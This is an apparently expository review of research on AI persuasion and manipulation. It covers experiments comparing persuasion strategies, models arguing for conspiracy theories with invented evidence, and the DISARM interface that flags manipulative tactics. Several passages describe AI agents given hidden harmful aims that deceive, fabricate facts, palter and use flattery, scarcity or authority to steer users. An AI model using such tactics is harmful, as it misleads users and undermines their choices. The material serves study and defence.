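Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for risks such as manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches one of these levels could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Lower alert thresholds indicate that a model may be getting close to a critical level.

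Google DeepMind applied the method in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), published four months before the full study. According to the report, Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the baseline without AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold for manipulation, and the company judged it acceptable to release. The report calls its critical level for manipulation "exploratory" because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage.

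The decision depends on efficacy because the framework is about capabilities, and Google DeepMind focuses on harmful outcomes when applying it to manipulation. A model could use far more manipulative cues than its predecessor without coming closer to the critical level, as long as it changed no more minds. This is defensible for a framework about severe harm, but a model that passes the test may still treat users dishonestly. Anyone concerned about process harm would also want the cue rates.

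Comparing each model with earlier ones also has a weakness. If every new model were slightly more persuasive than the last, each increase might be too small to reach statistical significance, although the total over several generations could be large. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, as long as later tests use the same tasks and cards. As the health results show, changing the cards could shift an odds ratio even if the model stayed the same.

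King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing the materials so that others could run the same studies. She describes them as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but the evidence better supports her warning that behaviour in the laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. According to King, the company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. It also plans to study sound, images and video, and models that can take actions for a user, which might not need to persuade the user to buy something if they have access to the user's bank account.

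## Which techniques move people

Chatbots change people's opinions most when they fill a conversation with factual claims, according to large experiments in which researchers assigned persuasion strategies at random. None of the strategies relied on authority appeals or manufactured urgency, and only one resembled social proof. There is much less direct evidence on these three techniques, and some of it is easy to misread.

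### Eight strategies assigned at random

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest comparison. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and used 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final agreement between participants who had a persuasive conversation and a control group that did not.

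Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to do one of the following:

- present facts and evidence
- tell stories
- draw out the user's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- appeal to the user's moral values
- show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones ("norms")
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
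- choose freely among all of these

The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which gave the model no strategy. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

The norms prompt is the closest to social proof. It gained at most 1.4 points over the basic prompt, since that was the gain of the second-best strategy. But this measures the effect of instructing the model to use norms, which may differ from the effect of adding one sentence about them. A model that fills its reply with what most people think has less room for other arguments, so the result doesn't show how mentioning the majority would change the effect of a fact-filled reply.

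Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count checkable claims and found 466,769. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. The researchers also randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may change a reply's length, structure and tone as well.

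Factual claims and authority appeals also overlap. "The Office for National Statistics found that rents rose last year" is a checkable claim that also appeals to the authority of an official body. The experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the authority, so if such sentences are common in fact-filled replies, some of the persuasion attributed to information may be due to authority.

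Training had a similar effect to prompting. The team built a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, open-weight models wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and about one claim per conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual user added less than half a point on average.

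When the models made more claims, a smaller share of them were accurate. A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

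When told to use fabricated information, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of asking a model for as many facts as it can produce.

Hause Lin and colleagues reported a compatible result in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, models persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

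### AI against human persuaders

If facts are what persuade, a model should have an advantage over people, who type slowly and remember less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which received the information prompt. Their human opponents competed for cash prizes, and the debaters also chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

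| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It did not significantly improve their results.

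The AI outperformed coached debaters when it wrote its usual 294 words per message in under a second, but it did no better than them when limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

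The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching increased the debaters' claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice that many and persuaded people no better. Either each additional claim persuades less than the one before, or the debaters did something else well. The limits on the AI also changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

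A confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead over the human persuaders. The AI used fewer intensifying words than they did, though it also hedged less, and controlling for these differences did not reduce its lead. This is relevant to authority because technique counts miss the authority that comes from sounding like an expert. But the measure of tone covers only certain words, and a long reply full of figures may sound expert without using words like "definitely".

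### Getting people to act

A strategy that changes opinions may not be the best at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

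In the second of two experiments, talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The team again compared eight randomly assigned strategies, this time ones that psychologists associate with action.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
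| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

The other four were between 16.2 and 20.6 points. One was anticipated regret, which involves asking people to imagine being sorry that they didn't act. It is perhaps the technique most similar to urgency in any of these experiments, since both stress what a person loses by waiting, but it doesn't require a real or invented deadline.

Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.18), but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The information prompt's poor result for signatures is better evidence that the two effects differ than the lack of correlation is.

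Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Supporters don't need another argument and may only need someone to ask them to sign. This would explain why the choice of strategy made a fairly small difference to signing, with the best and worst strategies 7.5 points apart.

People can change their behaviour substantially when given facts about the action itself. In an experiment on donations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual gifts to Save the Children achieve. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to professional canvassers. The AI used only this strategy, so we don't know whether another would have raised more. The sums were also small,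 and giving up part of a bonus is easier than parting with money one already has.

### Persuading people of false claims

Political issues usually have true arguments on both sides, but a model arguing for a conspiracy theory will normally run short of good evidence, which makes conspiracy theories a harder test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

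| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Not stated |

GPT-4o could raise belief in the theories about as much as it could lower it, with or without its usual safeguards. Claude, Grok and Gemini, which had explicit permission to invent evidence, changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2 had the same permission but mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell.

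There was no control group, so these results are changes in people's views from before the persuasive conversation to after it. Costello and colleagues left one out because people in earlier experiments hardly changed their views after chatting about something unrelated.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. The paper attributes the reduction largely to refusals. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, often because it presented facts against it, and belief in the theory dropped by 14 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, though, these conversations account for a little under half of the reduction, and the rest came from weaker persuasion when the model complied.

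Even then, the accurate version had some success. Only 5.9% of its claims supporting the theories were clearly false, but it could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. An auditor who checked each sentence would find little wrong with such a reply, or with one that quoted a genuine expert out of context or cited a correct statistic about what most people believe.

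By contrast, fabricated information did not make a model more persuasive about politics, probably because the models had plenty of true material to support ordinary policy positions. Without fabrication, a model has much less to support a false claim.

Here too, changed beliefs did not always change what people would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would have posted in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, it rose by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Nobody posted anything, so the experiment measured only intention.

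### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later contest with human persuaders, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

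Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because psychologists generally find that opinions last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments, and a rapid stream of long messages leaves little time for that. They saw no sign of faster fading, but the remaining effects are so small that the comparison is imprecise. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

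Corrections can work much sooner. After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, Costello and colleagues told them that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to below its level before the AI promoted the theory. Users who encounter the same falsehood in an ordinary chat will rarely get a correction that quick and specific.

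Fading effects matter less if the person has already acted. A customer who signs a two-year contract the same evening is still bound by it after the enthusiasm fades. Manufactured urgency might therefore cause harm mainly by making people decide sooner, even if it doesn't make them more convinced. None of these experiments measured that. A study could test this by letting some participants decide immediately and making others wait a week.

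### A direct test of the three techniques

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) varied authority, social proof and urgency directly. It builds on their earlier benchmark, DarkPatterns-LLM. Each of 120 participants completed 12 tasks in which an AI gave a suggestion, sometimes in neutral wording and sometimes with one of four kinds of framing. Software generated the framings at low, medium and high intensity.

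The main result is a "behavioral vulnerability index", which runs from 0 to 1.

| Framing | Low intensity | High intensity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Social proof | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Neutral | – | – | 0.22 |

There are several reasons not to rely on the apparent findings that all the techniques work, authority works best, and more intense wording works better.

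The index combines whether the person followed the suggestion, a trust score, and the person's emotional reaction, which software inferred from their written comments. It therefore doesn't measure behavior alone, and the paper doesn't give the weights. If all three counted equally, someone who calmly followed the advice could get the same score as someone who rejected it and was annoyed. The paper also doesn't report separately how many people followed the advice under each framing, which most readers would want to know.

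The trust score makes the index even harder to interpret. Asif and colleagues define it as the change in a person's trust in AI, but the formula subtracts the score from 1. If the formula is taken literally, someone who came to trust the AI more would count as less vulnerable.

The urgency condition covers "scarcity, fear, or time pressure", so its score can't be attributed to deadlines specifically. It includes both a frightening message with no time limit and a calm note that an offer ends on Friday, and these could easily have different effects.

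Some of the paper's statistics are also inconsistent. It gives the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, for what appears to be the same relation. It reports that framing explains 41% of the relevant variation in the index (a partial eta squared of 0.41), but the test result beside that figure implies about 19%. These may be errors, or the numbers may come from different calculations that the paper doesn't explain.

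Another index measured how far the effects persisted after a week. It was 0.61 for authority appeals and 0.49 for social proof. Neutral replies scored 0.32 even though they contained no manipulation, so 0.32 is a more useful baseline than zero for the other two scores.

Participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, averaged 29 years old and had all used chatbots before. They may be more or less susceptible to these techniques than other people. The ranking of the techniques is especially doubtful, because the paper reports an overall difference among the five conditions but no separate test of authority against social proof. The study is reasonable evidence that wording can change people's reactions, but its support for any claim about which wording changes their decisions is weak.

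In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), a study of online sales, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz randomly assigned American consumers to see different design tricks promoting a digital service. Bandwagon messages worked moderately well, while "must act now" messages did not make people more likely to buy. This suggests that urgency is less effective than its popularity with marketers implies, but the study tested only one service, which few people were looking for. A countdown may work better on someone who already wants the product and is only deciding when to buy.

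### Cues and outcomes in transcripts

Researchers can also identify techniques in existing conversations and check whether people exposed to them changed their minds more often. Akbulut and colleagues did this for the policy conversations in Google DeepMind's experiments. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was promoting. Disparaging an out-group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change of belief.

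These correlations are exploratory, as the paper acknowledges. It covers only cues with more than 150 observations and doesn't correct for the number of tests, so some associations may be due to chance. The published results replace an earlier version that contained a data-filtering error. The written results don't mention an association for false urgency or social conformity pressure.

Guilt is also associated with failure when the persuaders are human. Petrova and colleagues compared techniques with outcomes in their Save the Children conversations, 53.6% of which ended in a donation. Donations followed 32.7% of the conversations in which the persuader used guilt and 56.0% of those in which they didn't. The gap was about 23 percentage points whichever language model labelled the conversations, even though the models disagreed when labelling guilt.

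Reciprocity, such as offering to match a gift, was associated with more donations (72.2% versus 52.2%). Apart from single techniques like this, the broad categories of strategy a persuader used barely helped predict the outcome. How positive and interested the other person sounded predicted it better.

The data have almost nothing to offer on urgency, because so few messages received that label.

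### How resistance misleads

Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt may backfire because people resist when they feel someone is limiting their freedom to choose. They also point out that cause and effect could run the other way, since persuaders may turn to guilt when friendlier approaches have failed.

A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 open users, 60% of whom will be persuaded, and 100 resistant users, 20% of whom will be. The guilt cue has no effect, but the chatbot mostly uses it when a user resists, so 10 of the open users and 50 of the resistant ones receive it.

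| | Open users persuaded | Resistant users persuaded | All users persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the guilt cue | 6 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Did not meet it | 54 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 64 of 140 (46%) |

Within each group the guilt cue makes no difference, yet in the combined figures it seems to cut the chance of success by 19 percentage points. The same distortion could make a slightly helpful cue look harmful, and would make a harmful one look worse than it is.

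The timing of guilt in the donation conversations fits this explanation. Petrova and colleagues found that people donated in 45.9% of conversations where guilt first appeared early, 34.3% where it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% where it first appeared late. A persuader who is still trying new approaches near the end has probably not yet persuaded the other person. Donations were less common even with early guilt than with none, so guilt may still backfire, but the effect would be much smaller than 23 points.

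The same problem can make a technique look more effective than it is. One of the examples of reciprocity is "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The first two words suggest that the other person had already agreed to give. Likewise, a model may disparage an out-group more once a user has shown that they dislike it, which would make disparagement look persuasive.

Statistical adjustment helps only partly. When Petrova and colleagues adjusted for how positive and interested the other person sounded, guilt appeals were still associated with lower odds of a donation (odds ratio 0.60). But they measured these reactions over the whole conversation, including after the guilt appeal. If the appeal put someone in a bad mood, adjusting for that mood removes part of the appeal's harm from the estimate. The adjustment also misses people who were unwilling from the start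 but stayed polite.

Another approach compares techniques among people who are equally willing to donate. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) sorts cases by the person's current intention to donate. After a negative reaction, credibility appeals, which are close to authority appeals, were among the few strategies that worked. After a flat refusal, asking for a small donation first or appealing to emotion helped a little. A technique's average success may therefore hide large differences between stages of a conversation. However, the automated persuader chose its own strategies and may have responded to signs of willingness that the categories don't capture.

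Random assignment solves the problem, because chance puts similar numbers of open and resistant users in each group. To test a single technique, researchers could write one helpful reply and add a randomly chosen sentence that cites a named expert, accurately says what most people do, mentions a deadline, or makes a neutral remark of the same length. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who accept the advice, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group.

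## Whether users notice

Few people who have talked to a manipulative chatbot mention manipulation afterwards unless asked. Researchers have reason to ask, because if manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, then whether a reply manipulated someone depends partly on what that person was aware of. Users' reports are also a second way to detect a technique, since an annotator can mark an urgent sentence in a transcript but can't tell whether it made the user feel rushed.

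### Remarks that nobody asked for

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues on purchases and emotional problems, each participant had three conversations of at least ten turns each with the same agent, then wrote their overall impressions. The researchers did not ask about manipulation, but they coded whether each comment mentioned signs of influence, such as a suspicion that the agent had an ulterior motive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

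| Agent | Financial: mentioned influence | Emotional: mentioned influence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 40 (0%) | 1 of 39 (2.6%) |
| Hidden aim | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

The three agents differed significantly in the financial conversations (p = 0.001) but not in the emotional ones (p = 0.41). The difference between the two manipulative agents (5 and 11 people) could be due to chance.

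These percentages are minimum rates of noticing, since a person could notice the influence and write about something else. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of it. Part of their evidence is that between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful, but a person can find an agent helpful and still notice its influence.

In the financial conversations, the agent with a list of strategies drew the most remarks about influence, yet it moved people to harmful options about as often as the agent without a list. The group that noticed more was therefore no safer overall. The published figures don't link each person's comment to their decisions, so the 11 people who remarked on the influence may still have resisted it better than the other 27.

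### Which techniques people consider hidden

People may be better at noticing unpleasant techniques than pleasant ones. Muir and colleagues had 164 people in the UK rate their 42 techniques from the recipient's point of view. The ratings covered how openly the speaker's intentions showed, how much choice the listener would have, how well the technique would work and how much harm it could do.

Participants saw persuasive techniques as covert but fairly harmless, and manipulative and coercive ones as overt and harmful. The researchers had followed the philosophical definitions and predicted that people would see persuasive techniques as open and manipulative or coercive ones as covert. Persuasive techniques such as friendliness and humour can hide what a speaker wants.

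Part of this result may come from grouping manipulation with coercion, because a threat only works if the listener notices it. Judging a technique in a survey is also easier than spotting it in a conversation. Still, the result suggests that asking people whether they felt manipulated will mainly detect forceful tactics. That could help explain why so few people in the emotional conversations mentioned influence, since the agent relied heavily on pleasant associations and charm. A calm statement that most people choose the annual plan may be just as easy to overlook.

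### Doubting the figures and accepting the story

Noticing that something is wrong with a message doesn't always protect the reader. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 602 people short arguments written by Claude Sonnet 4 on ten subjects, such as lab-grown meat, drone registration and a ban on selling petrol cars. They chose subjects on which many people had no firm opinion.

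Participants were in ten groups. Eight groups read arguments that used a single deceptive strategy, one read arguments that combined three, and a control group read only factual arguments. Half the arguments supported the participant's initial view and half opposed it. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after reading each argument.

The most effective strategy was "information manipulation", which means inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly. When an argument of this kind opposed a participant's view, it moved that view in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. "Uncertainty exploitation", which keeps a claim vague and leaves the reader to disprove it, succeeded 57.3% of the time. Both strategies changed opposing views significantly more than the factual arguments did.

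Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for the two strategies closest to authority appeals and social proof. "Authority misuse", which includes invented endorsements and experts quoted out of context, moved opposing views 39.7% of the time. "Appeal to social norms" covers tradition as well as majority opinion. This test is more direct than most because people were randomly assigned a strategy to read. But each argument was 250 or 300 words long and used one strategy throughout, so the result doesn't show what a single expert's name adds to an otherwise good reply.

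The team had ten other people think aloud as they read arguments based on the two strongest strategies. One reader called a statistic "too absurdly high" but added that, without the numbers, "I thought it could be possible." Another strongly opposed the ban on petrol cars, then read in an argument with made-up research that electric cars would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. This reader doubted the figure but found the general point plausible, and moved to neutral.

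A reader can reasonably reject a number and keep the argument, since electric cars don't produce exhaust fumes whatever the exact figure is. But an invented figure can make a weak argument seem stronger even after the reader has discounted the figure. Ten interviews are too few to show how often that happens. People who have to say what they are thinking may also read more critically than they would at home.

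One reader did react against one-sided persuasion after noticing it. This person had no firm view on the subject and wanted to hear both sides, but the model argued for only one. That made the reader think of counterarguments and move slightly toward the other side.

In the main experiment, 34.4% of participants gave the reply's authoritative feel as a reason for changing their minds, and 52.8% said it felt like logical reasoning. But participants may not know what actually changed their minds.

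### Marking tactics inside the chat

Software could point out manipulation that users miss. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that marks manipulation and tested it on 488 people in the US. Everyone asked for advice from the same manipulative agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The study randomly assigned 238 people to the interface with the marks and 250 to an ordinary chat window.

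The agent was based on the one Shen and colleagues used in their study of everyday advice. It had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Before each reply, it chose one tactic or none from a list of 17 that included flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It could use each tactic at most three times and had to back off when the user resisted.

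The marks worked as follows:

1. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply. A short tutorial followed.
2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work and the hidden aim it might serve.
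4. A summary showed what share of the replies had used a tactic. Users could open it at any time, and it appeared in full at the end.

The design came out of interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. One said the tags put a name to a feeling they already had, that the agent "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." The prototype's agent was often so blunt that people recognised the manipulation without help, so the team made it subtler for the experiment. The experiment therefore shows what marks add when manipulation is fairly hard to see.

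Participants sent between seven and ten messages. Those without marks moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with marks moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). Confidence in the final rating rose by about 11 points in both groups, so greater confidence did not indicate that a participant had resisted the agent.

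The software offered each person topics on which their belief and confidence had been lowest. Unusually low ratings tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing has happened, so some of the change in both groups may not be due to the agent. That wouldn't explain the gap between the groups, but it could mean that the marks removed more of the agent's influence than the headline figure of 78%.

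The timing of the final summary could have made the marks look more effective than they were. Participants read it just before they rated their belief again, so it reminded them that the agent had been manipulating them. Some may have given a lower rating to avoid appearing gullible. Another rating a week later would help show whether their beliefs had really stayed the same.

Marks that explain particular sentences may work better than a general warning. In Salvi and colleagues' experimental bookshop, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly. But those shoppers were choosing a free book, while the DISARM participants were rating a belief, so the two studies are only loosely comparable. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of their interface together, so their results don't show whether the tags, the explanations or the stated aim caused most of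 the effect. They also don't report separate effects for marks on authority appeals or scarcity.

### After people learn the agent's aim

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers told both groups that the agent had used manipulative tactics and what its aim had been. Participants then rated its advice again. All ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the advice | No marks: before | No marks: after | Marks: before | Marks: after |
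|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of it" (paraphrased) | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Before they learned the aim, people with marks rated the advice as worse and more biased than people without marks did, and were less willing to act on it. Both groups thought less of the advice once they knew the aim, but people without marks still rated it more favourably on every item. Even after learning the aim, they were more willing to act on the advice (3.63) than people with marks had been beforehand (3.23).

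This suggests that marking tactics during a conversation has more effect than disclosing them afterwards. People who have spent ten minutes taking advice seriously may find it hard to discount it all at once. A simpler explanation is that participants had answered the same five questions shortly before and wanted to be consistent. They didn't rate the belief itself a third time, so we can't tell how far the late disclosure undid the agent's influence on it.

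### Objecting to a tactic and following it anyway

Smith and colleagues found that marks lowered people's rating of the agent as ethical by 1.78 points relative to the unmarked group, but lowered their willingness to act on its advice by only 1.01. They take this as a sign that awareness doesn't fully carry over into behaviour. The gap could also be reasonable, since manipulative advice may include something useful and participants were asked about acting on only some of it.

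The companion-app experiments provide clearer evidence. The fear-of-missing-out message kept people talking longest, even though raters found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. But the raters and the people chatting were different groups, so this doesn't prove that anyone recognized the message as manipulative and stayed anyway.

The DISARM chats also show how people respond once warned. In the group with marks, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance. Another 28.4% disputed the agent's claims, and only 4.6% challenged its motives, for instance by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. The 40.5% figure probably overstates how passive people were after the warning, because it includes messages sent before the warning appeared.

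Users who resisted less tended to move further towards the agent's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging the agent's motives was not reliably associated with the direction of the change. People who were hard to persuade in the first place may have argued more, so these results don't yet justify advising users to argue about facts rather than motives.

### Asking can create suspicion

Asking people directly about manipulation identifies some who would not otherwise have mentioned it, but it also makes people more suspicious. Participants in Sabour's study were not asked directly, and only 1 of the 79 who had talked to a neutral agent mentioned influence. False alarms were rare, but many people who noticed something may not have reported it.

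Smith and colleagues asked people directly whether the advice was biased towards a conclusion. Those without marks gave an average of 4.30, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some of them had probably sensed the agent's aim, but others may distrust any chatbot when a researcher asks about bias. The experiment had no honest agent to compare with, so we can't separate these explanations.

A study of whether users notice manipulation needs to include an honest agent for comparison and ask everyone the same question, preferably after an open question about their impressions. Suppose 60% of people who talked to a manipulative agent said yes when asked if it had tried to steer them, and so did 50% of those who talked to an honest one. The answers would barely distinguish the two agents, so the 60% would not be good evidence of widespread awareness.

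People's judgements of what would persuade them are also a limited guide to what does. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which perceived and actual effectiveness correlated at 0.42. By that figure, perceived effectiveness accounts for about 18% of the variation in actual effectiveness (0.42 squared). Surveys can help researchers choose which techniques to test, but can't replace testing.

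### Marks on honest advice

Tags that mark persuasion techniques could do harm if they make people ignore good advice. A scarcity tag under a message about a real tax deadline might lead a user to put off filing, and an authority tag might make a user distrust a sound quotation from a doctor.

The DISARM results offer only indirect evidence on this risk. Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups by the end of the experiment, when everyone knew about the manipulation. The marks made a clear difference on one of four questions, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with marks and from 4.60 to 4.54 without. The larger drop might be a sensible response to meeting a manipulative agent, or it might make people too suspicious of honest ones. To find out, researchers would have to add marks to an honest agent's replies and see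 whether people stopped following good advice.

Warnings can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing a bias led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Their own participants showed neither effect on average. But their experiment covered a single session, and warnings tend to become less effective when repeated.

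False marks would be much more common in a real product. DISARM took its marks from the agent's own plan, which an outside company's chatbot wouldn't provide. When the team tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). With a detector that poor, users would see warnings on honest replies and none on some manipulative ones, and they might reasonably assume an unmarked reply is safe.
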